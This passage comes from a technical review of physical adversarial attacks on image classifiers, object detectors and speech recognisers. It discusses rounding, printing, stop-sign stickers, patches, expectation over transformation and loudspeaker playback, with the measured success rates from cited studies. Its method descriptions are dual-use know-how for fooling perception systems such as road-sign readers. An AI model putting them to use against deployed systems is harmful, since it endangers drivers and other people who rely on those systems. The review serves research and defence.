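| L-BFGS (Szegedy's original method) | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
| Decision-based boundary attack | ImageNet | 100% | 28% |
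| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |

These figures result from a systematic effect of rounding, which erases changes of less than half a grey level. A very small perturbation spread over a whole picture consists largely of such changes. Random noise alone cannot explain the figures, because in the flat model at least half of all minimal perturbations still work after noise is added.

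The ranking needs some caution because Bu and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet pictures, and they warn against comparing the tools directly because the target networks and settings differ. When a tool aims at a particular wrong class, any other answer counts as a failure, even another wrong one. But each tool was tested before and after rounding on the same network and pictures, so the drop in its success is informative.

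An adversarial image can also survive without a large margin. The iterative attack in the table changes every pixel by whole grey levels, so rounding does not alter its perturbations. The one-step attack lost a few images to rounding because its budget of 0.3 equals 76.5 grey levels. When Bu and colleagues changed the budget to exactly 76 levels, it lost none.

Rounding also hurt some attacks that are not designed to minimise the perturbation. Bandits, a method that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, fell from 94% to 11%. This kind of search usually stops at its first success to save queries, which would also leave the image near the boundary.

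Carlini and Wagner had written that rounding would "slightly degrade" an adversarial example, which seems hard to reconcile with a fall to 10%. However, their published success rates were measured after they had repaired the rounded images pixel by pixel, and this repair never failed in their tests. Users who simply saved an attack tool's output did not get this repair, and Bu and colleagues found many questions on the software site GitHub about why adversarial images stopped working after being saved.

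Bu's group also designed an attack that searches only among valid whole-number images, and its success rate was close to 100%. An attacker can therefore deal with an inaccurate calculation either by leaving a margin larger than the error or by including the source of the error in the calculation. The second option is easy for rounding because rounding follows an exact, known rule.

### Compression, blur and brightness

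In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested the individual changes that an image might undergo on its way through a camera. They ran three attacks on Inception v3. The first was the one-step gradient attack, and the second was an iterative attack that changes each pixel value by one grey level per step. The third, the least-likely-class attack, is also iterative but moves the image towards the class that the network considers least probable, so that the error is drastic, such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane.

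Each of these attacks works within a budget ε, given here in grey levels, rather than minimizing the perturbation. The iterative attacks take enough steps to reach that limit. The experiment therefore tests how well perturbations with some margin survive, which is a more demanding test of the argument than using minimal ones.

To compare attacks, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate d of a transformation:

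d = (images the model gets right when clean, wrong after the attack, and right again after the transformation) / (images it gets right when clean and wrong after the attack).

The formula leaves out images that the model misread from the start and attacks that never worked. A low destruction rate benefits the attacker.

In a test on 1,000 pictures with ε = 16, changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and ordinary iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class examples. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80 or 90% of the examples from the iterative attacks. No transformation destroyed all the examples.

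These differences are consistent with the survival formula. Lower contrast weakens the perturbation and the evidence for the true class about equally, whereas blur and compression mainly remove fine detail.

The effect of noise is harder to explain with a flat boundary. With so many dimensions, random noise should hardly move the score unless the attacked image lies very close to the boundary, and these attacks were not designed to keep it there. Perhaps the iterative attacks moved images into narrow regions where the wrong answer depends on a precise combination of pixel values. The photographs also suggest this.

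### Printing and photographing

Kurakin and colleagues then printed pairs of clean and adversarial pictures on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone. Software used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photograph and cut out the individual pictures. They held the phone roughly parallel to the page in normal indoor light, but deliberately did not carefully control the distance, angle or lighting. If the software could not find a corner code, they discarded the photograph, which removed at most 10% of the pictures in any experiment.

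For each attack and budget, they used two sets of 102 pictures, one of them chosen at random. For the other, they kept only pictures that the network classified correctly when clean and confidently misclassified after the attack. The wrong class had to have a probability of at least 0.8, and the correct class could not be among the network's top five. The second set represents an attacker who can check the results on a computer and print only the most promising pictures.

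The table shows the destruction rates for printing and photographing, judged by the network's first choice.

| Attack | Pictures | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| One-step | confident errors | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Iterative | random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterative | confident errors | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
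| Least-likely class | random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely class | confident errors | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

A larger ε generally helped the attacker, as the theory predicts. For confident errors from the one-step attack, raising ε from 2 to 16 cut the destruction rate from about a half to a twentieth. The choice of attack mattered even more. At ε = 16, printing and photographing the images destroyed 5.1% of the confident errors from the one-step attack and 87.5% of those from the least-likely-class attack.

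The length of the perturbation cannot explain this gap. The one-step attack at ε = 2 changes nearly every pixel value by two grey levels. The least-likely-class attack at ε = 16 takes 20 steps of one level each, which would typically change a pixel value by about 4.5 levels even if the direction of each step were random. Its perturbation was therefore probably longer, yet it failed in 87.5% of cases, compared with 49.5% for the one-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtler patterns of the iterative attacks, which a camera is more likely to destroy.

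#### Confidence on the computer and survival on paper

At every budget, the more confident errors survived better than the random ones for the one-step attack but less well for both iterative attacks. One might expect them to survive better in all cases, since a high score for the wrong class is a large margin by one measure. Each comparison involves at most about a hundred pictures per set, so a single difference could be chance, but all eight comparisons for the iterative attacks differ in the same direction.

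Selecting confident errors also changes which pictures are tested, and this probably distorted the comparison for the one-step attack. At ε = 8, the network recognised 77.1% of the clean photographs in the confident set. In the random set, it recognised roughly 91% of those it had classified correctly on the computer. The confident set therefore contained pictures that were harder to recognise on paper even without an attack, which may explain part of the better survival. For the iterative attacks, recognition of the clean photographs did not differ consistently between the two sets, so the selection is unlikely to explain the unexpected result.

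Kurakin's group suggests that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" of pixel values that printing and photography destroy. A large logit margin is therefore not enough, because the score must also stay high under the changes that a printer and camera actually make to the image. Optimising only on the digital file does not favour images with this property, and more steps may even make them less robust to those changes.

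#### How much survived

The destruction rate can make a failed attack look partly successful, because printing and photographing also cause errors on clean pictures. At ε = 2, the network recognised 93.1% of the photographs of confident least-likely-class examples and 92.2% of those of their clean counterparts. The perturbation no longer had a measurable effect, although a destruction rate of 93.1% might suggest that 7% of the attacks still worked.

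Strong one-step perturbations survived printing and photographing very well. For random pictures and ε = 16, the network recognised 36.3% of the adversarial files and 36.4% of their photographs, compared with 79.8% of the clean photographs. The attack survived less well when measured by top-five accuracy, which rose from 58.8% on the files to 67.7% on the photographs. Among pictures that the network confidently misclassified after a one-step attack at ε = 16, printing and photographing returned the correct class to the top five in 39.4% of cases, but to first place in only 5.1%.

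Kurakin and colleagues concluded that a significant share of adversarial images survive printing and photographing. An attacker using the one-step method at ε = 16 could expect about two thirds of the photographs to be misclassified. The researchers stressed that they had made no effort to help the patterns survive, and described their figures as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could achieve. The experiment therefore supports the view that larger, coarser perturbations often work after printing and photographing, even though weak or finely patterned ones usually fail.

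These figures date from 2016 and describe one printer, one phone and one network, with the phone held almost straight above the sheet. Bu and colleagues recount that some later researchers simulated rotation, scaling and brightness changes while computing the perturbation, and others used photographs taken from several distances and viewpoints. This work showed that attacks can succeed under more varied conditions than Kurakin's group tried. The high destruction rates of 2016 were measured on patterns computed for a digital file, so they are weak evidence about patterns designed for a camera.

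### Substitute models

Replacing the target model usually changes the boundary far more than replacing the chip. The cosine rule of the flat model extends to targets that are easier or harder to fool than the substitute. Let θ be the angle between the two models' weights, and let the clean image lie at distance 1 from the substitute's boundary and D′ from the target's. A perturbation that overshoots the substitute's boundary by κ fools the target if

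(1 + κ) cos θ > D′.

With κ = 0, the perturbation works only on a target that is easier to fool on this image than the substitute. If cos θ is 0.8, for example, the target's boundary must be at least 20% closer to the image than the substitute's. At the same angle, a perturbation 1.5 times the minimum also works on targets whose boundary is up to 20% further away than the substitute's. If the two models have little in common and cos θ is 0.1, the attacker needs ten times the minimum to fool a target as robust as the substitute.

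The three factors that Demontis and colleagues found to affect transfer fit this account fairly well. The alignment of the two models' gradients corresponds to cos θ. A target whose loss changes steeply with its input tends to have a small D′. The third factor, how much the substitute's loss surface varies, has no counterpart in a flat model. It resembles the problem that Kurakin and colleagues found with photographs, because an attacker who maximizes an irregular loss can reach a high value at a point specific to the substitute.

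Biggio and Roli's case for confident attacks follows from the same inequality, because going further past the substitute's boundary protects the attacker against differences between the substitute and the target. Schlögl and colleagues likewise note that attackers who want transfer push as deep into the wrong class as their budget allows, whereas an input that identifies a processor must land in the thin strip between two boundaries.

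There is less direct evidence on how much the extra confidence contributes than the idea's wide acceptance suggests. Demontis and colleagues did not test minimal perturbations, so their experiments cannot show how those would have done under the same conditions. The geometric argument is strong for a smooth boundary. But the photographs from 2016 show that a higher score on one model need not help elsewhere, and there is no obvious reason why fine patterns should work better on a second network than through a camera.

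In a small test within their 2026 hardware experiments, Möller and colleagues examined how little a model has to change before its output changes for an input at the decision boundary. They took the models they had altered to give conflicting labels on different GPUs and trained them further on a small amount of clean data. After one training step, the conflict remained in 5.98% of cases for a vision transformer, 0.34% for a ResNet and none for an EfficientNet. Running the models in a lower-precision number format removed the conflict less reliably, leaving it in about 10 to 25% of cases. Most users would regard a model as the same after one training step, but that step usually moved the boundary by more than the distance between its positions on the two chips. These inputs had practically no margin. Ordinary adversarial examples lie further from the boundary and could survive the same step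 without difficulty.

A camera and a change of model can both weaken the same attack. If the camera passes 70% of a perturbation's effect and the target's weights are at 60 degrees to the substitute's, only 35% of the intended effect remains, provided the camera weakens the whole pattern evenly. The attacker then needs nearly three times the minimum perturbation, before any allowance for noise. Kurakin and colleagues found that an attack can still work under both conditions. They showed printed adversarial pictures to a phone app that ran a different model from the one they had attacked. The app recognised a clean print of a washing machine but misclassified two adversarial versions. They demonstrated this on only a few pictures and reported no success rate.

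## Attacks optimised over many simulated conditions

The printed pictures of 2016 were photographed with a phone held almost straight above the page, whereas a car's camera sees a road sign from a changing distance and angle. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested whether altered stop signs would fool a moving camera and concluded that they mostly would not. Two other groups soon responded with patterns designed to work across many views.

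Lu's group took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car, cut the signs out of 100 of them and altered each sign with three standard digital attacks. The perturbations were large. The one-step attack allowed changes of up to 51 grey levels, about three times the highest limit that Kurakin and colleagues had used for their printed pictures. The target was YOLO, an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds in a scene and labels the box, whereas a classifier gives the whole image one label. The researchers printed the signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

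| Version of the sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres the perturbations had no measurable effect, but YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so this is weak evidence about how they affect a detector that is working well. At 0.5 metres the iterative attack cut detection by more than half. The published destruction rates for this attack are 32% at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. These match 21 of 65 signs and 24 of 28, so they apparently cover only signs that YOLO had found in the clean photographs. Kurakin's group selected pictures by the results on digital files, so its destruction rates are not directly comparable with these.

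Lu and colleagues blamed distance, because a camera further away cannot resolve a fine pattern, but some of their own perturbations worked better from further away. They computed these one-step perturbations for a road-sign classifier, using 30 other signs, and showed the prints to YOLO. It detected 47% of the perturbed signs at 0.5 metres and 7%, or two signs, at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the clean ones. The researchers noted that the one-step patterns were coarser. A coarse pattern can therefore still work at a distance where a fine one is lost, even on a model it was not computed for.

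For the road test, they fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO processing two frames a second. In one run, the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They suspected this was an ordinary detection error, and argued that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames, so an error confined to a narrow range of distances would do little harm.

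The paper's title overstates what its experiments show. The group computed each perturbation for a single digital view, and admitted that its attack on YOLO wasted effort on outputs unrelated to stop signs. The paper leaves open whether anyone could construct a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

### Optimising for an average

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed that adversarial examples can be made to survive changes in viewing conditions, such as rotation. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects*, a 2017 blog post by their group, labsix, illustrates how fragile ordinary adversarial examples are with a picture of a cat, altered so that Inception v3 labels it guacamole. After a slight rotation, the network labels it a tabby cat again.

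Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises one perturbation for its average effect over many simulated viewing conditions. For an original image x and a chosen wrong class y′, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that will

maximise E[log P(y′ | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] ≤ ε.

Here t is a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, drawn at random from a distribution the attacker chooses. P is the probability that the model gives the wrong class, and E is the average over the transformations. d measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same transformation. Athalye's group measured d in a colour space where distances roughly match perceived differences. In practice they subtracted a multiple of d from the objective instead of imposing a fixed limit on it.

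Averaging over simulated conditions changes which patterns are useful to an attack. Shifting the chessboard pattern sideways by one pixel reverses its effect on a linear score. The effect averages to zero over the two positions, so including the pattern does not improve the average result. A smooth pattern that helps in both positions still helps on average.

The logarithm also discourages excess confidence. Raising the wrong class's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 under one condition adds about 0.1 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 under another adds 2.3. The optimisation therefore gains most from improving the conditions under which the attack still fails. This builds margin across conditions, whereas an ordinary most-confident attack keeps raising the score at a single point. A pattern with a high average score can still fail from a few angles.

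Covering more conditions usually takes a larger perturbation because the most effective direction varies between them. In the flat model, suppose a clean input lies at distance 1 from the boundary under each of two viewing conditions, and the most effective directions differ by an angle φ. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary under both conditions points midway between the two directions and has length 1/cos(φ/2), which is 1.15 for an angle of 60 degrees, 1.41 for 90 and 2 for 120. If the directions are exactly opposite, no perturbation works for both. With k conditions whose best directions are mutually perpendicular, the length is √k, so a hundred such conditions would require ten times the minimum for one.

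These figures only illustrate the tendency, because real viewing conditions overlap, but Athalye and colleagues observed it too. A perturbation that had to withstand only rotations of up to 30 degrees could be smaller than one that also had to withstand shifts and changes of scale.

### A turtle and a baseball

In simulation, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each under 1,000 random transformations, including rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way. On average, Inception v3 gave the chosen wrong class 96.4% of the time. They then altered the surface colours of ten virtual objects, targeting 20 wrong classes for each, and rendered them from all sides. The average success rate was 83.4%, and the average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times that in the photographs. The two tests used different images and gave different weight to keeping the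 changes hard to see, so viewpoint may not explain the whole increase.

The group then had two objects 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. Inception v3 recognised the unaltered versions every time.

| Object | Chosen wrong class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, altered to look like a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, altered to look like an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

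Many of the other errors were close to the intended one, such as classifying the turtle as a revolver or a holster. labsix advertised that the turtle was classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", but the paper's 82% figure doesn't support that claim.

The simulation used to make these objects was crude. The printer reproduced colours badly, so the group simulated colour channels up to 30% too weak or too strong, and brightness between half and double the original. They predicted that a better printer, or a more detailed model of its colours, would have allowed a smaller perturbation. An attacker who knows little about the real conditions can thus compensate by simulating a wider range of them, but this makes the perturbation more visible.

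The test did not settle the question about cars. The simulated camera distance varied by only a fifth, while a car approaching a sign covers a much wider range. The attackers had full access to the one network they fooled, and they chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects. They reported no comparison with a turtle printed from a single-view attack, so the experiment does not show how much EOT contributed.

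### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worked with full-sized road signs. They argued that purely synthetic transformations can miss physical effects, so they optimised over photographs of real signs as well as simulated changes. Some perturbations covered the whole sign like a faded poster, while others were black and white stickers meant to pass for graffiti or abstract art.

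The group photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They also filmed some signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. Their two classifiers were trained on an American and a German collection of road signs. The table gives the share of images in which a stop sign was classified as the intended speed limit sign.

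| Perturbation | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

A majority vote over frames would not have corrected errors this frequent. With the abstract stickers, the American classifier ranked the wrong label first at all 15 positions, although at one of them it gave the speed limit a probability of only 0.37, against 0.31 for the stop sign. In Kurakin's experiment, even highly confident errors from iterative attacks mostly disappeared after printing. The networks and images differ, but the contrast fits the idea that success across many conditions matters more than high confidence under one condition.

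In these tests, the researchers helped the attack by cropping every image to the sign by hand, to match the pictures used in the optimisation. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the intended label in 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They produced a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. The group drove only on a straight road, assumed full knowledge of the classifier and tested neither detectors nor commercial sign readers. Gilmer and colleagues object that the altered signs are "far from subtle".

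### From classifiers to detectors

Lu's group addressed the cropping in a second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the other group's pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as the real ones.

Lu and colleagues argued that cropping closely and resizing removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the classifier receives the image. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern's position varies when it reaches the labelling stage. They also pointed out that the classifiers used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where an attacker may need to change fewer pixels. The random crops partly support the point about position, since they reduced the errors the attacker intended but left most labels wrong.

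However, running a detector on these videos changes the model as well as the cropping. The stickers were computed for two small classifiers, so their failure on YOLO is evidence that they transfer poorly between models. It does not show whether a detector would resist a pattern computed for a detector. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced such a pattern.

Within months, three of the four researchers published an attack of their own, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the method of Eykholt's group and confirmed that the earlier perturbations were not enough to fool detectors. It also introduced new posters and stickers that made a detector ignore a stop sign at varying distances and angles. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes an attack on Faster R-CNN with "overt" perturbations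 that a person would probably notice. A later survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), explains that perturbations in physical attacks on detectors are visible because they must be large enough for the camera to capture.

The first paper was therefore right that perturbations computed for one digital view usually fail on the road, but wrong to conclude that physical attacks were no cause for concern. Later patterns did fool detectors, though they were much larger than minimal perturbations.

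### Patches

Once a perturbation has to be visible anyway, an attacker can stop trying to keep it small. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced part of the image with a printed pattern. They used a version of EOT that averages over backgrounds and positions as well as rotations and sizes. The patch can take any colours, and only its area is limited. The attacker does not need to know the scene in advance, so the calculation no longer has to approximate it.

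A patch that covers a tenth of an Inception picture and changes each value there by 0.5 has an L2 length of about 82, some 250 times the average minimum of 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner found. In the linear model, a perturbation that long would still work after losing much of its contrast. But some of that length is needed because the same patch has to work on every background.

Brown and colleagues inserted their patches digitally into 400 random images at each of several sizes. Patches targeted at "toaster" fooled the networks far more often than a photograph of a real toaster of the same size, even when the patch was computed on four networks and tested on a fifth. For printed patches, they gave only a demonstration, with no success rate. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster"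 with 99% confidence. The patch also fooled a phone app with an unknown model to some extent, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

They suggest that a classifier, which must choose one label for a scene with several objects, chooses the most conspicuous one, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They therefore expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch lies and to label the rest of the scene as before. Fooling a classifier with a patch is thus different from making a detector miss a sign.

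Their paper also questions whether attacks need to be subtle. Many systems run without anyone checking each input, and a person who does notice a patch may take it for art. A defence that covers only small perturbations offers no assurance against such patches.

### The simulator is an approximation too

EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen distribution, so its success depends on how well the simulated conditions cover the real ones. Engineers who train robots in randomised simulations face the same problem. In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019) tried to learn part of the simulation from data. They printed and photographed 200 pictures, then trained an image-generating network to predict how a digital picture would look after the same process.

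They used 102 ImageNet pictures to compare this approach with earlier attacks, and took over 3,000 photographs across all their experiments. Each attack targeted the class to which Inception v3 gave the lowest probability. Every attack succeeded on all the digital files. The table shows the results after they printed the pictures and photographed them from the front.

| Attack | Noise level | Intended wrong class | Original class |
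|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 97% |
| Iterative | 30 | 0% | 69% |
| Iterative | 70 | 1% | 45% |
| Method of Eykholt's group | 30 | 55% | 17% |
| EOT | 30 | 78% | 3% |
| EOT on a real photograph of the print | 30 | 84% | 2% |
| EOT on a simulated photograph | 30 | 91% | 0% |

This comparison is the clearest test of what a larger perturbation can achieve. More than doubling the permitted noise of the iterative attack caused more arbitrary errors but almost never the intended one, whereas EOT produced the intended error in 78% of cases at the lower noise level. An attack may use less than its full budget, so the actual sizes could differ from the nominal ones, but a larger budget still did not make up for the wrong pattern. The fourth step of the argument must therefore be qualified, because margin helps only if it lies in directions that the imaging chain preserves.

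Jan and colleagues credit their learned simulation with the further gain from 78% to 91%. But they applied it to the picture before computing the perturbation, and then added the perturbation to the simulated photograph, so the learned network did not model what printing does to the perturbation itself. Starting from a real photograph of the print, which should have been the ideal simulation, worked slightly less well. The researchers suggest that the simulated photographs were easier to attack because they had lost some features of the original object. Part of the gain may therefore come from weaker evidence for the true class rather than a more accurate model of the camera.

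The advantage grew when they turned the page away from the camera. At 45 degrees, their method produced the intended class in 62% of cases, compared with 33% for plain EOT, although they had photographed all 200 training pictures from the front.

They also changed one component at a time. The table again gives the share of photographs labelled with the intended wrong class.

| Changed component | EOT | EOT on a simulated photograph |
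|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 91% |
| Phone | 68% | 90% |
| Printer | 91% | 97% |
| Network: Xception | 45% | 54% |
| Network: MobileNet | 21% | 37% |
| Network: ResNet | 17% | 35% |

Using a different phone weakened the attack only slightly, and a sharper printer strengthened it. Switching to a different network weakened it much more. That loss was considerably smaller when the researchers fed in the digital files directly, so the camera and the change of model combined to weaken the attack. Optimising over viewing conditions makes an attack more robust to changes in those conditions, but gives it only limited protection against an unfamiliar model.

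A simulation can also omit a condition that makes the attack fail. In Two Six Technologies' *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a researcher describes two failed attempts to hide a person from a detector with everyday materials. The first design used squares of coloured tape on clothing. In the simulation every square faced the camera and was evenly lit, but the real tape followed the curves of the body and lay partly in shadow. The second used cardboard and face masks, which the researcher wrongly expected to stay flat and face forward.

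The account is anecdotal and includes no success rates. The researcher blames the simulation, but the procedure may also have contributed. In the first design, the program added tape only until the detector stopped finding the person in the simulated picture, which would leave the design close to the decision boundary. The argument predicts failure most strongly for a design that has little margin and was computed in an inaccurate simulation.

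### Sound played over a loudspeaker

Attacks on speech recognition have the same problem. An attacker can add a quiet perturbation to a recording so that the system transcribes a sentence nobody spoke. This works when the file goes directly into the system but usually fails when a loudspeaker plays it in a room.

A microphone picks up sound directly from the loudspeaker and also its reflections from the walls, which arrive at slightly different times. If a reflection travels 17 centimetres further than the direct sound, it arrives half a millisecond later. That is half a cycle of a 1,000-hertz tone, so the two partly cancel at that frequency. Moving the microphone changes which frequencies are weakened. This also distorts ordinary speech, but speech contains many redundant cues to each word, while a faint perturbation may depend on an exact balance between frequencies.

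Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested adversarial audio in simulated rooms. Ordinary perturbations always produced the intended sentence when the audio was fed in directly, but never did after the room simulation. The simulation also raised the word error rate for unaltered speech from 4.5% to 15.4%. Similarly, the imaging process removed fine perturbations from road signs but left the signs recognisable.

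The researchers then applied EOT to simulated rooms. They first looked for a low loudness limit at which a perturbation still worked in one random room. They then raised the limit by a fixed amount and optimised the perturbation until it worked in a set of random rooms, which amounts to adding a margin to an approximate minimum. In 100 new rooms from the same simulator, the system transcribed the whole intended sentence 63% of the time. Raising the limit further increased this to 65%. The measure is strict because one wrong word counts as failure. If each word of a ten-word sentence had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the whole sentence would succeed only 60% of the time.

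With the added loudness, listeners noticed noise in all of these recordings, compared with 6% of the clean ones. When Qin and colleagues tried to hide the perturbation beneath louder parts of the speech at nearby frequencies, the attack's success rate fell to about 50%, and listeners still noticed noise in 83% of the recordings. The researchers acknowledge that even their robust perturbations did not fully work when played aloud in a real room, so the simulated rooms did not capture every condition that matters in a real one.

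*Imperio* (2019) claims to have closed this gap for the speech recogniser Kaldi, with perturbations that work in real rooms the attacker has never measured. Evidence from voice authentication, where a system checks who is speaking, is less favourable. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack whose optimisation included an estimate of the room's acoustics, which succeeded in 98% of digital tests but only 50% of tests over a loudspeaker. The survey, whose literature search extends to March 2026, concludes that such perturbations often fail when played aloud, and that cloned voices are the more mature threat because they work without access to the model. A cloned voice also replaces the entire recording, much as a patch replaces part of a picture, so the attacker does not depend on a faint signal surviving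 the room.

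## Outdoor measurements on research models: how consistent the effects are

Athalye's and Eykholt's groups showed that an attack can work outside the computer, but they used too few photographs to reveal much about where it stops working. Other researchers have since tested printed or sewn patterns at more distances and angles and under more lighting conditions, usually on a model the attacker knew completely.

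### One patch seen from many positions

Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *AdvScene* that the risk from a patch depends on the whole range of viewing conditions in which it works, and that most tests sample too little of that range. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 pictures per scene from different positions. They designed each patch to make a classifier give one chosen wrong label, and tested it on the same network they had used to compute it.

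The AdvScene paper compared the photographs with two kinds of computer prediction. The overlay method warps a flat picture of the patch to match the viewing angle and pastes it into the scene, much as EOT does during optimisation. The paper's own method, AdvScene, reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from ordinary photographs, fixes the patch to the reconstructed surface and renders it from any camera position. The table gives the share of images that received the intended wrong label.

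| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
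| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The overlay's average predicted success rate, 51.7%, is fairly close to the 45.3% measured in the photographs. But in close views from a steep angle, it predicts 59.9%, while the real patches worked only 0.19% of the time. A rate of 0.19% requires at least 513 photographs, so a small sample does not explain the gap. Yuan and Zhang attribute it to the overlay preserving a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses when seen from the side.

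A steep angle cannot be the whole explanation, because the patches worked best at similar angles from one to three metres away. The published figures combine all seven objects. If the close, steep views came mainly from one or two objects with weak patches, part of the contrast would be due to those objects rather than to distance.

The average also depends on where the photographer stood. If each of the eight ranges had equal weight, the average would fall from 45% to 39%. A camera in a car is normally more than three metres from a road sign, and at those distances the patches worked in only 20 to 25% of photographs.

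An average success rate also doesn't show whether a patch's failures are scattered or clustered. Suppose a patch hides a sign in half the frames as a car approaches. If the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in a given run of ten frames is about one in a thousand. If the same average comes from a patch that works in every frame within ten metres and in none beyond, the detector recognises the sign from farther away and then misses it in every remaining frame.

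AdvScene's accuracy also varies with distance. Its overall predicted success rate is within 0.7 percentage points of the rate measured in photographs, which Yuan and Zhang describe as 99.3% consistency. But it overestimates success by 15 to 17 points beyond three metres, and underestimates elsewhere partly offset this in the overall figure. Yuan and Zhang therefore concentrate on short and medium distances when they use the method on a larger scale.

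For that larger test, Yuan and Zhang rendered patches in 59 scenes centred on a single object and 28 driving scenes with road signs. They produced 2,457 views of each scene by varying nine camera settings, one at a time. These views cover each setting almost continuously but leave out combinations, such as a short distance together with a steep angle. The patches worked best near the view used to compute them, and their success rate at producing a chosen wrong label fell sharply as the camera moved away from that view. In the driving scenes the decline was lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only.

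Patches computed without EOT had almost no effect away from the original view. Most of the improvement came from simulating changes of position, scale and perspective, while simulating blur, noise and compression alone helped very little. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and steep angles. Penalising the L2 length of the pattern made little difference to where it worked. These results come from renderings, but they suggest that perturbation length did not limit these patches.

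Older benchmarks cover many places instead of many views of one place. APRICOT (2020) is a collection of photographs of printed patches in public places. REAP (2023) adds patches realistically to photographs of real road signs, so the backgrounds are real but the patches are not printed. Yuan and Zhang point out that each image in such a benchmark has a single distance, angle, background and lighting condition. A large collection can show how often patches work across many settings, but not the distance at which a particular patch fails.

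### Patches on and around cars

The design that works best in digital tests may not work best on a real object. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. They report that the strips were more effective in digital tests, but that the roof patch was generally more effective on real cars.

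Their digital tests are new, but their table of physical results cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) and matches that paper's values and frame counts. The physical evidence therefore appears to date from 2021 and to concern the earlier group's patches.

Du's group computed the patches with full knowledge of the target, a YOLO detector they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. The roof patch measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres, and each of the three ground strips was 3.2 metres long. The group filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table shows how much each pattern reduced the objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. The figures for printed patches are for stationary cars in sunlight.

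| Place and patch | Random pattern, digital | Optimised patch, digital | Printed patch, grey car | Printed patch, white car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
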